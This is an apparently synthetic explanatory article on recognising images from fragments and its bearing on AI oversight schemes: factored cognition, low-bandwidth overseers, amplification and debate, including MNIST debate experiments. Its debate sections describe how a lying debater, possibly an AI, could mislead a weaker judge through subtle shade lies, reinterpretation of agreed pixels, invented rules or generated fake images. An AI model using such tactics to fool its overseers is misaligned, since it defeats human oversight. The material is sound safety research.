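# Recognising patterns when each worker sees only a fragment

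## What it means to recognise something from fragments

Recognition from fragments means identifying an image, or a pattern in a body of data, by dividing the material among many workers, who may be people or programs. Each worker sees only one part, called a fragment. A combiner, which may be a rule, a person or a program, turns the workers' answers into one verdict. Examples include work in radiology, astronomy, brain mapping and the policing of bank transfers. Recognition from fragments also matters to AI safety, because some researchers hope to oversee powerful AI systems by breaking hard judgments into parts small enough for a person to check.

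A simple case is a photograph cut into squares that people see separately. Parikh (2011), in *Recognizing Jumbled Images*, took pictures of outdoor scenes, indoor scenes and single objects such as faces, motorbikes and watches, and cut each into a grid. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, saw one square by itself and picked a category from a list, for half a cent per label. Ten people labelled each square. The indoor pictures had 36 squares each and the others had 144, so Parikh used a random 36 from each of the others to stay within budget.

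The combiner was a vote. If p_i(c) is the share of the ten people who chose category c for square i, the score of that category is

S(c) = p_1(c) + p_2(c) + … + p_36(c)

and the category with the highest score wins.

People labelled single squares correctly more often than chance but far less often than they labelled whole photographs, partly because many squares from the object pictures showed only blank background. Combining the labels by vote was much more useful. Parikh had also shown people the same squares shuffled into one jumbled picture. The vote matched the usual answer to the jumbled picture about as often as the viewers matched one another, and it reproduced their mistakes. This comparison covered only 160 photographs. Ten out of ten viewers had named each one correctly when it was intact, and its jumbled version had drawn a consistent answer, so ambiguous photographs were already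 excluded. On the full collections, people recognised intact photographs significantly better than jumbled ones.

The squares therefore lacked something that the whole photograph contained. The general question is how much is lost in a given task, and whether better fragments or a better combiner can recover it.

### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is the proposal that hard thinking of any kind, not only recognition, can be split among many workers who each do a small, separate piece. The name comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation, whose *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving difficult problems by combining "mostly context-free contributions from individual agents who don't know the big picture".

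Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment. Someone with fifteen minutes and a computer can look up facts and do calculations, but cannot learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose this person could give up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has fifteen minutes and can delegate in the same way. Nobody in this tree thinks for longer than fifteen minutes, yet together they may solve problems far beyond any one member. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a small example in which a worker who has to multiply 351 by 5019 asks a second worker for 300 times 5019, asks others for the remaining parts, and adds up the replies.

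Language models can fill the same roles. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a managing model to split a problem among its workers. Under the prompt, workers will see neither the original problem nor one another's parts, so the manager must put everything a worker needs into that worker's instructions.

Proponents want small pieces for two reasons, one of which is that they are easier to check. When developers train a system only on its final results, an overseer has only those results to judge. In a tutorial for programmers, Ought argued that explicit steps are easier to supervise. Ought (2020) offers some evidence for this from text. Participants saw arguments for and against claims about film reviews, and each participant judged a single step. They separated true claims from false ones no better than chance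 when they saw no argument. With one or two layers of argument, the group beat chance across a range of settings, though Ought concluded only that the method can tell some valid arguments from some invalid ones. A written argument is also already divided into sentences, while a photograph has no ready-made pieces.

### The low-bandwidth overseer

The other reason for small pieces is security. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed training an AI system to imitate a group of cooperating overseers, then building a stronger group out of copies of the trained system, and repeating the process. He worried that an overseer might be corrupted by an input such as a misleading philosophical argument, a threat of blackmail, or an image built to exploit a quirk of perception. Ten copies of the overseer give no protection, because an argument that corrupts one will corrupt all ten, and a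 corrupted copy can pass the argument on.

Christiano proposed preventing attacks by making the inputs too small to contain one. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, called an overseer limited in this way a low-bandwidth overseer. Such an overseer can read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and can forward anything larger to other copies but cannot open it. Christiano guessed that a set of about 10^8 possible inputs would be safe and that one of 10^30 would not, but was unsure where between them attacks would start to appear.

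The lower figure is based on how much people could test. Someone who writes one query every 30 seconds through a working year produces about 200,000 of them, and ten people produce two million. Christiano expected testers who look for trouble to find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as testers who sample blindly. That brings a hundred million inputs roughly within reach of a determined team.

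Saunders converted the range into pictures. A pixel in a 4-bit greyscale image has 16 possible shades, so n pixels can form 16^n images. Six pixels give about 17 million, and 24 give about 8 × 10^28. The overseer may therefore look at somewhere between 6 and 24 pixels at a time. In text, the same range is 5 to 20 arbitrary lowercase letters, or 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. For comparison, Parikh cites earlier work in which people recognised faces in images of 16 by 16 pixels, a total of 256 pixels and more than ten times Christiano's unsafe limit.

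Saunders also argued that, because the set of permitted inputs is finite, someone could record in advance what the overseer does with each one and replace the overseer with the resulting table. So anyone who doubts that many lookup tables could recognise a cat should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

Some skill is bound to be lost when each worker sees only a fragment. Wei Dai, a critic of the scheme, gave the example of translation. A fluent translator draws on knowledge that they can use only when they see the whole sentence, and that they may be unable to state as rules. If each worker sees only a word or two, the translation gets worse. Christiano accepted this because he thought the group could still learn to use outside help, such as a dictionary or a human translator. He was more hopeful about images, which he thought workers could classify through a chain of ever simpler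 claims, ending with claims about single pixels.

### Moravec's paradox

Seeing looks even harder to divide among workers than translating. The classic reason is Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, while it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made the machinery fast, powerful and mostly unconscious, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult because people are bad at it.

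Recognition is unconscious, which matters for factored cognition. People can explain long multiplication because they learned it as a list of steps, but they recognise a friend's face at once and have no such list. Someone who sees well may therefore have no idea what to ask a worker who has only six pixels.

Engineers eventually got around the missing list by having neural networks learn from examples. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, and machines can now generally name the main object in a photograph. Other parts of vision have lagged. *BabyVision* (2026), published in January, set 388 questions on basic skills such as following a line or spotting a small difference; the best model scored 49.7% and adults 94.1%. In the same month, *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven, and linked the children's advantage to Moravec's paradox. Developers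 have since replaced those models, but weaknesses remained in the autumn. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each got it wrong in all three tries. Because Elorian chose which examples to display, they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

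Results on harder images are mixed. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a November test on scientific images, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of 161 questions (64%) correctly on all three attempts. The questions require scientific training as well as eyesight, so the score is weaker evidence about the paradox. Reasoning has meanwhile advanced quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

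In January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox, although that contrast seems to support it. Narayanan wrote that a test would need a fair sample of tasks, including those that are easy for both people and machines (judging how bright an image is) and those that are hard for both (predicting stock prices). Researchers leave these out because they find them dull or hopeless. People and machines differ on the tasks that remain, which guarantees a negative correlation between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for machines. Narayanan doubted the evolutionary explanation too, and noted that the main ideas behind the vision breakthrough already existed when Moravec's book came out. He also called AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research "very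 much unsolved", which is harder to maintain after AI's mathematical results in the following months.

In a more careful version of the evolutionary argument, Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, noted that the human genome is far too small to store the brain's connections, so evolution can only have tuned how the brain learns. On this account, the argument applies only to skills that are old and also mattered a great deal to survival. These skills vary little from person to person, and people mistake low variation for ease. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) made Moravec's paradox easier to measure in American jobs by splitting it into four parts: variation in human performance, the supply of data, tacit knowledge, and the gap in efficiency between human and machine learning.

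Of those four, only tacit knowledge bears on recognising something from fragments. Narayanan may well be right that the paradox cannot predict what machines will learn next, but people still cannot write down how they see. A trained network does not provide that description either, because it stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers rather than as steps a worker could follow and judge.

### Three questions for comparing cases

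Schemes for recognising things from fragments differ in what they divide, who selects the fragments and how they combine the answers. It is hard to compare the accuracy of two schemes without knowing all three.

Parikh divided images by area, but a scheme can also divide them by feature, so that one worker reports only on the shape of an animal's ears and another only on the colour of its coat. A large dataset is naturally divided by record, so one worker might see the transfers of a single bank. Each choice hides something different. Dividing an image into squares breaks up long outlines and separates distant parts, which matters if people perceive some arrangements as wholes, as the Gestalt psychologists held. Dividing transfers by bank hides a chain of payments that runs through several banks.

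How useful a fragment is depends partly on how it is selected. A fixed grid or a random draw can select fragments without anyone having looked at the picture, and Parikh used both. A selector who has seen everything, such as a debater who directs a judge to the one pixel that would settle a dispute, can make a very small fragment much more informative. But much of the recognising has then happened before the worker sees anything, and a dishonest selector can pick pixels that mislead. A judge's success with six well-chosen pixels therefore does not show that six random ones would be enough.

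**How does the scheme combine the answers?** In a vote, each worker reports once and the combiner adds or counts the reports. The order of the terms in Parikh's sum makes no difference, so the vote gives the same verdict on a photograph and on a shuffled version of it. The vote therefore cannot use whatever people gain from seeing the squares in their places.

In message passing, workers send results to one another and can ask further questions. For example, a worker who sees a line run off the right-hand edge of a square can ask the next worker whether the line continues. Ought adds pointers, which are references to data that a worker can forward without opening, so the group can handle a list of a million items that no member could read. With pointers and sub-questions, the workers can in principle carry out any computation.

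Workers could do the arithmetic inside a trained image network, multiplying and adding its numbers one pair at a time, and arrive at "cat". An overseer could check every multiplication and still not know why the answer was "cat", so splitting the work into small pieces would lose most of its benefit. It is harder to find steps that mean something to the people who carry them out.

Ought also saw a risk in long chains of small steps. Every worker may act sensibly on what they see while the whole computation goes wrong, because nobody is in a position to notice. Ought suggested letting workers inspect the full tree of questions and answers. But each worker can read only a small part of that tree, so the inspection depends on the same piecemeal reasoning that may have failed.

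## Telling a cat from a dog through claims about single pixels

Christiano's optimism about images came from a game for three people. Two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which animal it shows, and a judge who cannot see the photograph decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei presented the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a small model of a proposal in which two AI systems argue over a question and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner.

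Players assign the sides at random so that one debater has to lie, because two people who chose their own sides might both tell the truth. The debaters can say anything, true or false, and can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the photograph during the game, and that pixel always shows its true colour.

### How one pixel can settle a dispute

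Irving and colleagues describe a typical round. Alice says truthfully that the photograph shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot accept this, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. If Bob insists that the top is green, the two disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and Alice wins by revealing it.

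Each debater can reveal only one pixel but can describe as many as they like in words. If Alice gives a false colour for a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If Bob doesn't dispute her claim, the judge can treat his silence as agreement, since Bob would gain by exposing a lie. The judge therefore learns the colours of undisputed pixels without seeing them, and a debater needs to reveal a pixel only once, to end the game. Irving and colleagues concluded that the real limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it. This assumes that the judge treats one proven falsehood as decisive.

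The judge also learns a great deal from the rectangles. A debater who marks the eyes, nose and ears has drawn a rough sketch of a face, which the judge can recognise in the ordinary way. A single rectangle in a picture of 256 by 256 pixels can be drawn in about 1.1 billion ways, which is more than the 10^8 inputs that Christiano considered safe for a low-bandwidth overseer. Four rectangles can be drawn in about 10^36 ways, well past the 10^30 that he considered unsafe. A judge's success in this game therefore doesn't prove that a low-bandwidth overseer would succeed.

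The evidence that honesty wins is informal. Irving and colleagues reported that lying is extremely difficult once the players know the game, and that the honest debater usually wins, but they gave no count of rounds. The announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), adds that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard. A player outside OpenAI also noticed this difficulty. An honest debater can point to the eyes, mouth and paws at once, while a liar has to check each invention against everything said so far.

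Some of the honest debater's advantage may therefore come from human liars being slow. The same player suggested giving the liar a real photograph of the other animal, as similar as possible to the true photograph. An AI debater that can generate pictures could make its own, and would have a consistent story from the start.

Irving and colleagues left formal trials of the game to future work, and none with human players seems to have followed. Their measured results come from a separate experiment in which programs debated handwritten digits. The closest later work, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), uses text. Language models debate questions about a short story, and the judge, also a trained model, sees only the passages the debaters quote. Training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate. This supports the general idea of debate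 about hidden material, but a quoted sentence carries far more meaning than a pixel.

### Christiano's argument from debate to amplification

Christiano uses "amplification" to mean combining many copies of a worker into a group that can do more than any one of them. He wanted to know whether such a group could classify an image if each member saw almost none of it. His argument, which Saunders quotes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, is based on three rounds of an early version of the game.

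In that version, a debater might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If challenged on the ears, the debater might say that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. Each further challenge leads to a simpler claim, and the judge looks at a pixel only if the debaters disagree about it. Christiano saw these claims as a tree, with "cat" at the top and single pixels at the bottom. Workers could start at the bottom and move up. Some would report pixels, others would use those reports to decide whether there was an edge, and others would decide whether the edges formed an ear, until a worker near the top could answer "cat". Christiano believed that the honest debater wins quite easily, and that this "pretty strongly suggests" that amplification could classify the image.

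The argument has a gap at the start, because one round of debate produces only one path through the tree. The full tree would also contain Alice's answers to all the objections Bob could have raised but didn't. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by two strong opponents is still evidence about the whole tree. They compare it to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which opening move was best, even though the full reason depends on every game that could have followed. Because the comparison depends on strong opponents, three rounds against human liars who had to improvise are weak evidence that an honest debater could answer every objection.

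The difference between the debaters and the workers is larger. Alice has seen the photograph and knew where the eye was before she drew a rectangle around it, so she did much of the recognition when she chose that rectangle. Workers who have never seen the photograph do not know which of the 1.1 billion rectangles to ask about.

In principle they can manage without her by trying everything. Let d stand for the debate so far, and let V(d) be 1 if the debater who argues for "cat" can force a win from that point, and 0 otherwise. Then

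V(d) = the judge's verdict, if the debate is over

V(d) = the largest V(d + s) over all possible next statements s, if it is the cat debater's turn

V(d) = the smallest V(d + s) over all possible next statements s, if it is the dog debater's turn

A worker in the middle of this tree only has to pick the largest or smallest of the numbers it receives, which requires no knowledge of cats. If the honest debater can always force a win, the number at the top is 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog. Irving and colleagues make the general point with a result from complexity theory, which is that games of moderate length between two opponents can solve the same problems as calculations that delegate to moderate depth. This class of problems, called PSPACE, contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

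So Christiano's conclusion follows in principle, if honesty always wins. But the search is enormous, with 10^12 debates to judge even if there are only six turns and 100 possible statements at each. The workers at the bottom also have to judge whole debates, which are much too large for a low-bandwidth overseer. Irving and colleagues consider judges who can follow only a few statements at a time, and find that they would still be powerful in theory but might make more mistakes in practice.

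Supporters of amplification plan to avoid running the whole search by training a model at each round to imitate the group's answers. Christiano argued in the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that amplification could make even an exponentially slow method competitive this way. This reduces the computation needed if the model learns to predict the answers accurately. It is less helpful to anyone who wants steps a person can check, because the finished model may go from picture to "cat" without showing any.

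Irving and colleagues, including Christiano, wrote that debate can work even when it is "superhumanly difficult" to think of good enough sub-questions, a task that ordinary amplification leaves to people. Their example is choosing a holiday. Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge compares the two. Two moves are enough, however many destinations there are. A group that can only compare pairs, with nobody to suggest the best candidates, would need 999 comparisons in ten layers to choose among 1,000 destinations. Debate loses this advantage if developers train the part of the amplification system that asks the questions to look for inconsistencies in the answers, as an opponent would. Amplification then becomes more like debate, with a powerful system choosing where the workers look.

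Alice's task is also easier because she needs only one fact about one photograph to refute Bob's story. Workers who start from pixels need rules that work for cats in general, including cats that are curled up or turned away from the camera. Two lines that meet at 60 degrees could be the edge of an ear or the corner of a roof.

Later debate experiments offer little help with this step. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates with no explicit tree, where the judge reads the whole argument as one conversation. If that format succeeded, it would be evidence that debate can inform a judge, but it would not provide the chain of small claims that Christiano's workers were supposed to follow.

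### Disputes that no pixel can settle

The player outside OpenAI played several games and became more optimistic about debate. They also found features of cats and dogs that single pixels could not establish.

Pupils suited the game best. If the cat debater draws a tall, narrow box for the pupil and the dog debater draws a square one, some pixel must lie inside one box and outside the other, and revealing it shows which shape is right. Whiskers are better evidence of a cat than most features, but a single pale pixel could be a whisker, white fur or light reflected from dark fur. To show a whisker, a debater has to describe a long row of pixels and its surroundings, and the judge has to assemble them into a line.

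Small lies about shade are also hard to expose. In one game, a debater claimed that a pixel belonged to a pupil and revealed it. Its brightness was about 64 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which is rather light for a pupil but not impossible. The opponent then revealed a neighbouring pixel with a brightness of about 8, a much more convincing shade for a pupil. The first debater had misled the judge only about what the colour meant, since the colour itself was reported truthfully.

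A careful liar could plan a whole debate around small differences. Let x_i be the true brightness of pixel i, and let y_i be its brightness in a false picture that the liar has prepared. The largest lie the liar ever has to tell about a pixel is

D = the largest value of |x_i − y_i| over all pixels i

If D is too small for the judge to notice in an isolated pixel, revealing a pixel will not expose the liar, even though the two whole pictures may appear to show different animals. Exposing a small lie also uses up the honest debater's only pixel, so the liar can then tell a larger one unless the judge ends the game there.

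One reply was that debaters should state colours as exact numbers. Any false number would then be a definite lie, and the honest debater could list as many true ones as needed. The player answered that this works only if the judge has plenty of time. A judge who receives thousands of numbers has to turn them back into a picture, and the purpose of debate was to spare the judge that work.

The more serious problem is that the debaters can agree about every pixel but disagree about what the pixels show. Given a photograph of a black cat, a liar could claim that a patch of dark chest fur is the nose of a chocolate Labrador. Both debaters accept that the patch is dark, so revealing it doesn't settle the dispute. The honest debater has to find another fact that doesn't fit the false story, such as the shape of the pupils.

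Background knowledge causes a similar problem. The player once won by pointing out that the animal had tortoiseshell colouring, which the player said dogs cannot have. A judge who did not know this would have had to trust the player, and a liar could invent an equally convincing rule about dogs. Revealing a pixel would not expose the lie, because it can only test claims about the photograph.

A liar might also offer five arguments when the honest debater has time to refute only one. Irving and colleagues proposed that refuting one argument should be enough to win, unlike in ordinary debating contests, where a speaker loses credit for leaving points unanswered. They admitted that judges may find this rule unnatural and still believe a more persuasive argument that nobody has refuted. The rule is also poorly suited to conclusions that rest on many weak clues. A debater can summarise such clues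 and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, which works perfectly if the evidence from each clue can simply be added together. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether this method gives the right answer when clues combine in more complicated ways, as the parts of a face may do.

Honest disagreement is even harder to resolve. In another office game, the drawing could pass for either animal. One debater sincerely thought it was a cat and the other a dog. Both believed they had drawn the role of liar, so each argued for the animal they did not see. They did not disagree about any fact that a pixel could settle.

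### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

Wei Dai objected that Christiano's argument works only for categories whose differences the judge can explicitly understand. His counterexample was two people who look alike. Their friends can reliably tell photographs of them apart by subtle differences in features or proportions, but cannot say from memory what those differences are. Even if Alice and Bob agree on the exact distance between the eyes in a photograph, that does not help a judge who doesn't know which of the two people has that distance.

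The honest debater could try to teach the judge. Contributors to the discussion of the cat-and-dog game suggested pointing to a textbook. For two lookalikes, a debater could point to labelled photographs and compare measurements. This would work if the animals differ in a few measurable distances. It would be much harder if recognition depends on many slight differences together, or on knowing where to look. UNSW (2025), an Australian university, reported that people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces naturally look at the most informative parts. They may therefore choose good fragments without having a rule to pass on.

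Wei Dai saw the lookalikes as another version of his translation example. Christiano had already accepted that dividing the task in that example would mean losing some skill. After enough rounds, the group might know no French at all. Christiano called the result an "impoverished overseer" and counted on outside help to make up for what it lacked.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* Wei Dai questioned whether learning from outsiders would solve the problem. If the group shows a human expert large pieces of the input, a dangerous input may corrupt the expert, and the group would then learn from the corrupted expert. Showing the expert only small pieces loses the same unspoken knowledge as before. Showing an outside expert a whole photograph, for example, would bring back the risk that small inputs were supposed to remove.

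Wei Dai also asked whether workers who cannot use their own understanding are just "human transistors", carrying out a program that engineers could write directly. Christiano replied that people with small inputs can still express far more than hand-written code, but he gave more weight to his point that amplification can speed up a very slow method. Wei Dai answered that a slow method does not need human workers. Christiano agreed that this was possible. He thought that if amplification worked, there was about a 50% chance it would use an explicit method of reasoning that people understood, and a 50% chance it would use a messier one learned from people.

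For images, the explicit method would amount to writing a vision program by hand, which engineers gave up on when they let networks learn from examples. Ought similarly described its wider project as an attempt to succeed where old-fashioned AI had failed. It believed its main advantage was that it could tolerate calculations requiring exponentially large amounts of computation. That helps workers who know what to search for and have too many places to look, but it doesn't help them work out how to describe a cat's ear. Saunders reached a related conclusion, that a low-bandwidth system would not really learn to reason from humans. People would first have to work out the reasoning explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

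Another objection came from a sceptic of factored cognition, who compared a mind to a meeting of millions of small pattern detectors, most of which speak only when something they recognise comes up. In factored cognition, each participant delivers a report and leaves, so nobody is there to speak when the report becomes relevant to something else. For example, a worker who took a dark patch for a nose has already left by the time another worker finds the eyes in the wrong place for it.

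Message passing partly addresses this difficulty, because a later worker can ask about the patch again and include the position of the eyes in the question. But that worker has to realise that the old answer is worth questioning, whereas in a mind the detector would react by itself. A writer more sympathetic to factored cognition accepted the comparison and said that working on a hard problem feels like waiting for the right explanation to appear, but thought the difficulty might still be solvable.

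### A model with limited working memory

*Getting the Picture*, by the economists Akerlof, Holden and Li (2024), presents a mathematical model of someone who knows every pixel of a picture but does not yet understand what it shows. The model has one agent and no debaters, but it describes exactly the upward climb Christiano had in mind, and it sets a precise limit on how much the agent can consider at once.

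The picture is a grid of M by N black or white pixels. The agent starts with a store of knowledge, K_0, that contains the colour of every pixel and nothing about any larger region. It records each fact as a codeword, a string of zeros and ones. At each step t the agent loads some of its knowledge, W_t, into working memory, subject to

length(W_t) ≤ L

where L is the number of digits that working memory can hold. One pixel takes up one digit. Whatever follows logically from the loaded facts joins the store, and the agent can load it at a later step. If L is at least M × N, the agent can load the entire picture and deduce everything in one step. If L is 1, it can never combine two facts and learns nothing. Between these limits, the result depends on the picture and on the agent's codewords.

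Suppose four white pixels form a square and L is 2. The agent loads the two pixels on the left and deduces that the left side is all white, then does the same on the right. If "all white" has a one-digit codeword, the agent can load both conclusions and deduce that the whole square is white. If the codeword is longer, the two conclusions do not fit, so the agent cannot deduce that the whole square is white even though it knows that each side is.

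Akerlof and colleagues call this use of short codewords chunking, after research on chess players. In one experiment, experts who saw a position from a real game for five seconds remembered about 16 of 24 pieces, while novices remembered four. The experts did no better than the novices on random boards, which suggests that their advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces rather than from a larger memory.

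Chunking can save a lot of space. To confirm that a picture contains a horizontal line of n black pixels surrounded by white, an agent that loads everything at once needs 3(n + 2) digits, or 96 for a line of 30. An agent with suitable codewords needs only six. It loads two columns of three pixels, deduces that a line has begun, and stores this as one digit. It then loads that digit with the next column, deduces that the line is one pixel longer, and continues until it reaches white. In the same units, Christiano's safe limit of 10^8 inputs is about 27 digits and his unsafe limit of 10^30 is about 100. His workers could therefore measure a line of any length under either limit.

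The figure of six rests on the generous assumption that the agent needs no memory to keep track of which region a codeword describes. If the agent also has to use one set of codewords for regions of every size, the requirement grows slowly with the length of the line. The codewords come from outside the model. Akerlof and colleagues prove that the best set depends on the task, because only a few codewords can be short. Short codewords for lines are useful for measuring lines, but the model does not explain where an agent would get short codewords for the parts of a cat.

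It also leaves open how the agent decides what to load. Akerlof and colleagues ask only whether some sequence of steps succeeds. Choosing the best sequence would require foreseeing the big picture, which the agent in their model is designed to be unable to do. They set aside whether a general rule for choosing would work well. Christiano's argument needs such a rule, because the honest debater shows that a path exists but the workers have to find it.

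Photographs of cats bring in another difficulty, because no set of pixels logically proves that an animal is a cat. In a second version of the model the agent may guess. It measures how well a description c fits region R by

fit = (number of possible pictures of R that match both W_t and c) / (number of possible pictures of R that match W_t)

and accepts the description if the fit is high enough. Strict deduction is the special case in which the fit has to be 1. Guessing lets the agent reach more conclusions, but the order of the steps can now change the answer. In the well-known drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck, an agent that starts on one side may settle on "rabbit" and then see the duck's bill as a pair of ears. The agent may also accept "duck's bill" on the left and "rabbit's head" on the right, and never notice the conflict because it never loads both. Separate workers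 face the same risk whenever nobody compares their reports.

In this model, two agents who see the same picture can help each other if their codewords differ somewhat. One can then deduce things that the other cannot, and each new deduction may allow the other to make another. If their codewords are identical, each could work out alone anything the other might tell it. Amplification uses copies of a single overseer, so in this model the copies could divide up the work and finish sooner, but they could deduce only what one overseer could deduce with enough time.

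## Recognising digits when the judge sees four or six pixels

Irving and colleagues got the measured results in their 2018 debate paper by replacing the people in the cat-and-dog game with programs, and the photograph with an image from MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits. Two programs back different digits and take turns revealing pixels. The judge, a neural network, sees only those pixels, four or six in all, and decides between the two digits. The players cannot describe anything, draw rectangles or misreport a pixel, so a dishonest player can mislead the judge only by its choice of pixels.

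The experiment limits what the judge sees to simulate a judge who is less intelligent than the debaters. Few systems in 2018 were more capable than the people who would judge them, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters a picture that the judge could not see in full.

### How the game worked

Irving and colleagues trained the judge first. For each training image, they picked pixels at random from those that contained some ink and gave the judge their positions and brightness, along with the correct digit. A judge trained on six pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time, and one trained on four pixels did so 48.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. They kept both judges unchanged for the rest of the experiment, because training them during the debates would have required the correct answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

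An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so six pixels make up less than 1% of it. They still carry a lot of information, because their positions matter as well as their shades. There are about 3 × 10^14 ways to choose six positions, and about 9 × 10^28 possible inputs if each pixel can be any of 255 shades. That is not far below the 10^30 that Christiano considered unsafe for a low-bandwidth overseer.

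In each game, one player argued for the correct digit, which the experimenters supplied, and the other argued for a wrong one. The players were search programs rather than trained networks. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations of a game and spends more effort on the promising ones. Before each move, the program sampled 10,000 continuations and scored the final set of pixels using the same judge the players had to convince.

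The result depends heavily on whether the liar has to declare a digit before the game starts. Let s_c(m) be the judge's score for digit c when it sees the set of pixels m, and let t be the true digit. If the liar has declared digit l, the honest player wins when

s_t(m) > s_l(m)

If the liar has declared nothing, the honest player wins only when

s_t(m) > s_c(m) for every wrong digit c

A liar who has to declare a digit can still choose any of the nine wrong ones, so for each image Irving and colleagues played a game for every wrong digit and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of the nine games. The declaration still helped the honest player, who could choose different pixels to rule out each wrong digit instead of needing a single set that ruled out all nine.

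With the lie declared, the honest player won on 88.9% of the test images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Without a declaration, it won on 74.4% and 59.7%. The honest player also did better when it moved second. In the six-pixel game without a declaration, it won 81.5% of the time moving second and 67.4% moving first. With four pixels and no declaration, it won 51.0% of the time moving first, hardly better than the judge did with random pixels. Declaring the lie reduced the advantage of moving second to about three percentage points.

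Irving and colleagues thought the same effect explains why short debates can be powerful, since a liar who has committed to a story leaves fewer arguments to cover. In the cat-and-dog game, Bob committed himself to a story when he said that the green pixels were grass.

### Why the successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. The judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9.

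Irving and colleagues thought the likely cause was the rule that players could reveal only pixels with ink. Adding strokes can usually turn a 5 into an 8, so most of the ink in a 5 lies where an 8 would also have ink. When the digit is a 5, the honest player's best evidence is the gap at the lower left, where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules did not allow the player to show it. When the digit is an 8, the honest player can reveal ink at the lower left, which counts against a 5.

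The judge therefore failed partly because of limits on what the selectors could show it. Allowing blank pixels might have raised the honest player's score without changing the number of pixels or the judge's training.

### A rerun with a lone consultant

Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, a weak baseline because almost any informed choice of pixels might beat a random one. A natural alternative is consultancy, in which one informed agent picks both the answer and the evidence, with no opponent. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, describes a rerun that adds this comparison.

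The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten classes. They also made a "whitened" version of each collection, in which they transformed the images so that every class had the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values can do no better than chance on these images, so the judge has to use more complicated patterns.

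The rerun has no player whose job is to tell the truth. The agent names whichever class will earn it the best score from the judge. Let P(c | m) be the probability that the judge gives to class c after seeing the cells m. A consultant looks through all the classes and all the sets of four cells, and picks the pair with the largest P(c | m). In a debate, the agent reveals two cells, a, and an opponent replies with two more, b, chosen to make the agent's class look unlikely. The value of naming class c is then

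V(c) = the largest value, over the agent's choices of a, of [the smallest value of P(c | a, b), over the opponent's choices of b]

and the agent names the class with the largest V(c). In another version the two sides alternate, one cell at a time. There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, so the experimenters could calculate perfect play exactly.

The table gives the percentage of images each method classified correctly. For the consultant and the debate, this is how often the agent named the true class, which measures how often honesty was the winning strategy.

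| Images | Network that sees the whole image | Judge, four random cells | Judge, best-chosen four cells | Judge averaged over all sets of four | Consultant | Debate, alternating cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 60.6 | 99.2 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7 | 58.0 | 99.7 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5 | 66.7 | 90.5 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0 | 55.6 | 96.8 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
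| CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 39.3 | 70.2 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6 | 31.0 | 67.4 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

Choosing the cells well can make the judge much more accurate. On MNIST, the same judge is right 60.6% of the time with random cells and 99.2% with the best ones. To find the best cells, the experimenters showed the whole image to a network, which predicted its class. They then searched for the four cells that made the judge most confident of that class.

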